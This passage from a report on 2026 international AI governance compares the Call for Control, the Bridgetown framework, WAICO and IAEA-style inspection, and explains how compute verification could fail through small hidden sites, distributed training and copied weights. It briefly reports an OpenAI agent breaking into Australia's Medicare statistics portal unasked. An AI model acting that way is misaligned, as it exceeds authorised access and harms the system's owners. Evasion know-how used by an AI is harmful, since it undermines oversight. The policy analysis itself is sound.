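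The vagueness was partly deliberate. Stubb personally favours a UN body similar to the IAEA, but he left the form open so that governments that distrust the UN would not reject the idea outright, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, since both are more focused than the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown.

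News reports differ on how many countries signed. Finland's list, published on 21 September, has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. It therefore covers 20 countries and the Commission. InfoCom reports 22 countries, while a day after Finland's list, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the Commission. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission by late November (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

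France was not on the list in September. Readers may mistake it for a signatory because it launched the Paris Call, which Norway and Finland signed. Gill gave a total without naming the countries, so France may have joined since. Stanciuc also lists the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Some of the first signatories, such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have AI developers, but the most advanced developers are in the United States and China, so the signatories can ask for inspections but can't submit the companies that most need them.

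Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement is the wrong place to start because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

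Existing laws would work sooner, at least in places with power over the AI companies. But relying on them would leave Kenya and Moldova dependent on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington, which is part of the reason those countries signed a call for international measures. Governments could also enforce their current laws while they negotiate.

### The Bridgetown framework

On 23 November, at the end of the summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica reported that the framework would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. It would also include cross-border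 reporting of serious incidents.

The framework would give countries a structure on which to build their own safety systems. Before the summit, Gill explained that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary document of this kind in 2023, also called an AI Risk Management Framework, which suggests how organisations can identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI.

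Even an optional framework could solve practical problems. Guterres told the summit that he wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, without forcing every country into the same model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the agency that runs the portal rated the website's security flaw as low impact. A safety researcher might have rated the incident as serious because nobody had asked the agent to break in. If two countries rate incidents on different scales, neither can tell from the other's reports whether such break-ins are becoming more common.

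The promise of independent oversight is harder to reconcile with Gill's description. Without a treaty that gives them the right to enter a laboratory or see a model, overseers depend on a government or company for access. Guterres may have meant that each country should set up its own independent overseer, which would fit his wish for national approaches. Small countries would then have the least oversight, since they have the fewest experts.

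To narrow that gap, Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment, with an initial target of about $3 billion. The hosts' closing statement names no donors and makes no firm financial promises, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The article also found no sign that Washington or Beijing would support the framework. The United States has already rejected global governance of AI, although it planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

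### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the 2026 proposals with a founding treaty and a headquarters, which is in Shanghai. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, suggested it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended, and at the launch the next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

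Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and the total had reached 38 by 9 November (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Most signatories are in Asia and Africa, and the full list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call, so governments evidently don't have to choose between them.

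Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's aims include dealing with AI's risks, but its listed functions are mostly about development. It will train people, support open-source AI, try to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. It covers only civilian AI. Magliveras describes no inspectors and no power to stop a model.

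A Council of all the members decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of the members must attend, which is 26 of the 38, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. China has no veto, but as host and largest AI power it will have influence beyond its vote.

Companies have no vote, but they can give WAICO money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. Other governments and individuals can also contribute. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, mentions no similar role for charities or unions. It also questions whether members will shape the rules together or end up adopting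 Chinese standards, since most of them have limited technology.

WAICO members could adopt Chinese standards without being forced to. If WAICO gives a country a Chinese open-source model, training for its engineers on that model and a Chinese safety test, the country will probably use the test. This might be an improvement for a government that had no test before, but if the test missed a weakness in the model, the country might have nobody who could notice it.

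The WAICO agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China was the first, in early November. Russia accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The article gives the same date for the agreement taking effect but names no third country, so WAICO may not have legally existed by then. Magliveras warns that if only a few signatories follow, WAICO could start work as little more than an arrangement between two or three states.

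### The proposals side by side

| | Main functions | Legal force | Countries | Role of companies | Role of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style agency | Declarations, inspections, referral to the Security Council | Binding treaty | None yet | Open their data centres and records to inspectors | None by design |
| Certification body (Trager and colleagues) | Standards, audits of national regulators, trade bans | Binding on members, with trade pressure on others | None yet; a few major countries could start it | Answer to their national regulator | The body should give affected communities a voice, but the summary doesn't say how |
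| Call for Control | Standards, verification, meetings when models cross thresholds | None | 20 and the European Commission on 21 September 2026; 32 and the Commission by late November | Test their models and admit independent evaluators | Could supply some of the evaluators |
| Bridgetown framework | Common terms and tests, incident reports, help for poorer countries | None | Meant for all UN members; no official list of supporters at the launch | Submit advanced models to independent evaluation | Not specified |
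| WAICO | Training, supply of AI, alignment of standards | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | 29 on 16 July 2026; 37 on 31 July; 38 by 9 November | May give money if the Council approves | No stated role |

None of these plans gives companies a vote, so Altman and Amodei would have less formal power under any of them than an employers' delegate has at the International Labour Organization. They could still influence the technical work, especially under the Call for Control, which leaves companies to develop their own safety protocols.

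All five proposals give civil society a weak role. Even the Call for Control, which proposes evaluators with proper access, doesn't specify who should choose them or whether they may publish what they find. Governments could easily fix this by adding observer seats while the plans are still vague. It will be harder once a body has a charter that its members must vote to amend.

### What is scheduled

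Governments have several chances to take these proposals further:

- **15 December 2026.** The UN General Assembly holds an informal plenary, its first since Guterres's call in Barbados. Members can't adopt a resolution at an informal meeting, but they can show whether they support the framework.
- **2027.** Britain holds the presidency of the G20, which Burnham wants to use to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc reports. On 12 November 2026 Britain also agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI, including its international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
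- **3 and 4 May 2027.** The Global Dialogue meets in New York, where its co-chairs will try to reach common understandings among governments.
- **21 and 22 June 2027.** Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva.
- **Late November 2027.** Guterres's one-year deadline runs out.

None of these meetings can create an agency with legal powers on its own. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. At that pace, a body that governments agreed to pursue at the Geneva summit would open in early 2031.

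## What limits an international AI regulatory body

The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the IAEA, but an AI agency might have to open without the United States and China, which host most frontier developers. This is because the US government rejects global governance of AI and the Chinese government has not agreed to outside testing.

### Starting without the main powers

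Other treaties have begun without major powers, and the results depended largely on what those powers lost by staying out. France and China did not join the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France kept testing there until 1974 and China until 1980. Both also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. In the meantime, inspectors could check dozens of other countries, but the treaty did not limit French or Chinese weapons.

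The ozone treaty put more pressure on outsiders. Its members agreed to stop trading the restricted chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

A treaty can also lose members when major powers stay out of it. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty against landmines. Most members destroyed their stocks anyway, and the legal trade in landmines almost stopped. But in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided to leave. One of them, Finland, launched the Call for Control with Norway a year later.

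Without the United States and China, an international AI body could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. It could still agree on tests, collect incident reports and train inspectors, and its members could refuse to buy models that had not passed the tests.

The body would have more influence if its members included the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of those chips. Only three firms make the special memory they need, and two of them are South Korean. These countries could supply only buyers that accept inspections, but South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be unlikely to impose this condition on American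 companies. Taiwan is also not a UN member, which would make it hard to include in a UN treaty.

### What inspectors could check

Even if the United States and China both joined the body, each would want proof that the other was complying. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice-President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer as a reason to work on verification.

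Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that developers used their declared chips as they claimed, and that nobody has a large undeclared supply of chips. The paper describes six ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips that log what they run;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
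- sensors that measure things like power use;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

The sensors would work alongside spot checks. The developer would keep its training data, its code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on computers that both sides trust and see whether they got the same result. The power readings would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.

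Baker and colleagues think that each method could eventually work alone, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But governments can't rely on the three technical methods yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Visits by inspectors, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Mathematical proofs of what a developer trained and meters built into chips still need research. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their training.

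Some of the research is at a very early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a single Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden among other work. A frontier data centre can have 100,000 chips. The *Fingerprinting* paper gives a schematic design for a device that records a data centre's traffic. More money would probably help. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

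Small undeclared data centres are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group that campaigns on existential risk, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips fit in a fairly small building, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one test they rely on, image-recognition software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

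Sales records are a better way to find AI chips than searching for hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips instead. So few factories make them that inspectors could follow every new chip from the production line. Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

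### What inspectors would probably miss

Copied models are the hardest thing to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training. Proving to a rival that every copy is gone is, in Barnett's words, "an unsolved problem". Inspectors would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its developer finished training it.

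Developers may also be able to split training across several locations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new methods make such training harder to detect and shut down. Ansari quotes their finding that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on computers spread across continents. In one project, the computers had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with them.

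Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible to verify, citing the secrecy around advanced models, the huge number of users, and the many products that contain AI. He is right about a ban that covers small models or copies, but too pessimistic about training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, which are about as hard to hide as a large factory. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites when they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now.

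### Why a fixed limit stops working

A rule about large training runs has to define "large", usually by the number of operations the training takes. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same capability needs fewer operations each year. If a capability takes *C* operations today and that number falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will take *C*/*r*^*t* operations after *t* years.

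Barnett cites estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60. The table starts with a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | After one year | After two years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

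Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^26 operations because models trained with that many have begun to help people make biological weapons. A year later, a developer could comply with the treaty and still build an equally dangerous model, using a third of the operations or fewer.

The falling compute requirement also makes training easier to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. Satellites would probably find a site of that size. Two years later, reaching the same capability in the same time would take about 3,200 chips if the requirement fell threefold each year, or 800 if it fell sixfold, and satellites would probably miss a site of either size.

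Experts disagree on where to limit the computation used to train AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties, whose upper limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. There is also pressure to raise limits, because leading developers use more computing power every year and a fixed limit covers more and more models. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the few most advanced models, but the limit has to come down if the aim is to prevent a particular danger.

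One reply is to revise the limit regularly, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this. A treaty could also cut the limit by a set factor each year unless members voted otherwise, so that no country could keep an outdated limit by delaying the vote. But a lower limit would cover more companies and universities, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

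The other reply is to test what models can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats computing power as a first filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation. This is better than relying on computing power alone, since many large models may be harmless, but the filter would still miss small, dangerous models. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of, so they would use tests to adjust the computing limit, not replace it.

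*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power past algorithmic innovations had needed, and concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett therefore thinks that a halt to AI development lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research as well. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Few governments would accept restrictions on research today, and they would be difficult to enforce. Governments could interview leading researchers regularly, but many scientists would object, and a secret military programme would be hard to rule out.

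### How long inspections take to start

The IAEA existed within four years of Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, but its first inspection did not take place until 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. In 1959 the division responsible for inspections had five professionals, two secretaries and no inspectors, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1987). The agency's board approved its first inspection system on 31 January 1961 (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards*, 1961), but the system covered only fairly small reactors. The rules for large reactors came in 1964.

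Before Eisenhower's proposal, the UN had set up a commission in January 1946 to control atomic energy, but it failed because the Americans and the Soviets couldn't agree. If governments decided to create an AI agency at the Geneva summit in June 2027 and kept to the IAEA's timetable, its first inspection would be in 2035 or 2036.

AI companies release new models much faster than that. In 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra within a few months. A company that released just two major models a year would release about 17 before the first inspection.

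Governments can move faster when they want to. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. But that treaty had only two parties, and both knew how to count missiles. Meters in AI chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put them into wide use. Even if the work had begun in 2026, most chips would not have them until the early 2030s.

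Governments can practise inspections before a treaty exists. The IAEA reported that the United States offered to open four of its own reactors to inspectors before the agency's first inspection system began operating. A country with a large data centre could similarly invite foreign inspectors and find out which checks work and which reveal trade secrets.

Once an agency exists, it can respond much more quickly. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and inspectors from the existing chemical weapons agency arrived within six weeks. They oversaw the destruction of the stocks Syria declared, but Syria had kept others, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

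### What penalties are available

A regulatory body can find a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have made the country poorer, but it has not disarmed.

An AI treaty could let members suspend a violator's vote, stop buying its AI products or refuse to sell it chips. A ban on chip sales would work slowly, because the violator could keep using the chips it already had. Designers have therefore proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence. In one design described by Ansari, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. Such chips are still at the research stage, and someone with a chip in a laboratory may be able to remove its licence lock.

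Barnett writes that governments might have to use military force in extreme cases. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would also be worried enough to act against a violator. The threat of force might deter a weak country, but threatening to bomb a data centre in the United States, China or Russia could start a nuclear war. Bombing would also achieve little if somebody had already copied the model.

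A company is easier to punish than a country, though usually only its home government can stop its training or prosecute its managers. Other governments have to rely on controlling access to their markets. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Most directors would take a fine of that size seriously, though some might accept it if breaking the rule put them well ahead of a rival.

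The International Seabed Authority can already punish mining companies directly, by fining them or suspending their rights, because a company needs a contract with the Authority to explore the deep seabed outside national waters. An AI agency could have similar power if developers needed its licence to buy large numbers of chips.

The United States never joined the Seabed Authority, however. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and within days the US subsidiary of a Canadian company applied for one. An AI developer could avoid needing an international licence in much the same way if a major chip supplier stayed outside the system.

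### Who would control the regulator

Critics have also accused the Seabed Authority of being too close to the industry it oversees. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that the Authority had given a mining company's executives data on valuable parts of the seabed, some of them reserved for developing countries. The Authority denied wrongdoing. An AI agency would be at least as vulnerable to industry influence, because it would have to hire many of its experts from AI companies.

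Rivalry between governments would offer some protection against company influence. If officials did OpenAI a favour, Chinese and French delegates would have good reason to complain. Foreign governments don't usually watch national regulators so closely. But this rivalry helps only if members can see the evidence. A small technical secretariat that received companies' secrets and shared only its conclusions would be much easier to influence.

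Powerful countries could also misuse inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Chinese officials would worry that inspectors might copy a model's weights for the United States, and American companies would worry that inspectors might do the same for China. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides have vetted and that reveal only whether a developer has complied. This would reduce the danger, if anyone can build a system that both sides trust.

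A treaty might also help those already leading in AI stay ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear powers from full inspections. In return, they promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built its own bomb.

Barnett's plan would ban large new training runs but let companies keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Hospitals and businesses could keep the AI they rely on, so the halt would be much less disruptive. But the plan has a similar weakness, because American and Chinese companies would keep their lead and a country such as India could not build an equivalent model. A fairer treaty would give other countries access to the permitted models on reasonable terms and would expire unless members renewed it.

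An agency that could switch off chips everywhere would have even more dangerous powers. A government that gained control of it could shut down a rival's hospitals, banks and army along with its AI laboratories. Some designers would require several governments to approve a shutdown. If ten of the 15 governments on the agency's board had to agree, a strong country on the board would have to persuade nine others before it could cut off an enemy. But any six members could also block a shutdown against a country that had broken the rules.

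The agency might also have to watch more and more people. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to prevent governments from overreaching. As algorithms improve, developers could build dangerous models with less computing power than that. One of the four treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would already monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips, which could include one in a university department. Keeping the rule effective would eventually mean inspecting so many ordinary users that the inspections could themselves seriously threaten freedom. Nobody knows how soon that would happen, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

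### Smaller steps

Governments could get some of the benefits without a new agency. National regulators could accept each other's test results, while each country kept the power to block a model. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that could fit into this arrangement. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious cyber capabilities that attackers could foreseeably exploit. Smaller developers whose models lack those capabilities would have no extra duties.

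The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when regulators trust each other's work. Many countries relied on the approval of the American regulator, which had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, European regulators did more of their own checks before letting the aircraft fly again. AI regulators should also repeat some of each other's tests, particularly when a government is judging its own country's most valuable company.

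Incident hotlines are even easier to set up, and the one the United States and China have agreed on could be a model for other countries. Barnett suggests that the two governments also tell each other where their main AI data centres are. This would make surprises less likely and give future inspectors a starting point.

Narrow bans, such as the one Amodei proposed on using AI to develop biological weapons, are easier to agree on than a limit on frontier models, but they can be just as hard to verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A narrow ban is more likely to last if countries have their own reasons to obey it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries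 can't check each other's command systems, but neither has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

These steps could also lead to something stronger. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed rules for later agreements. Biometric Update reports that he wanted to start with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to begin negotiations.

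Governments successfully took a two-step approach to protecting the ozone layer. Their 1985 framework convention did not require any cuts in harmful chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol, which they added only two years later, did. The United States was one of the countries pushing hardest for those cuts.
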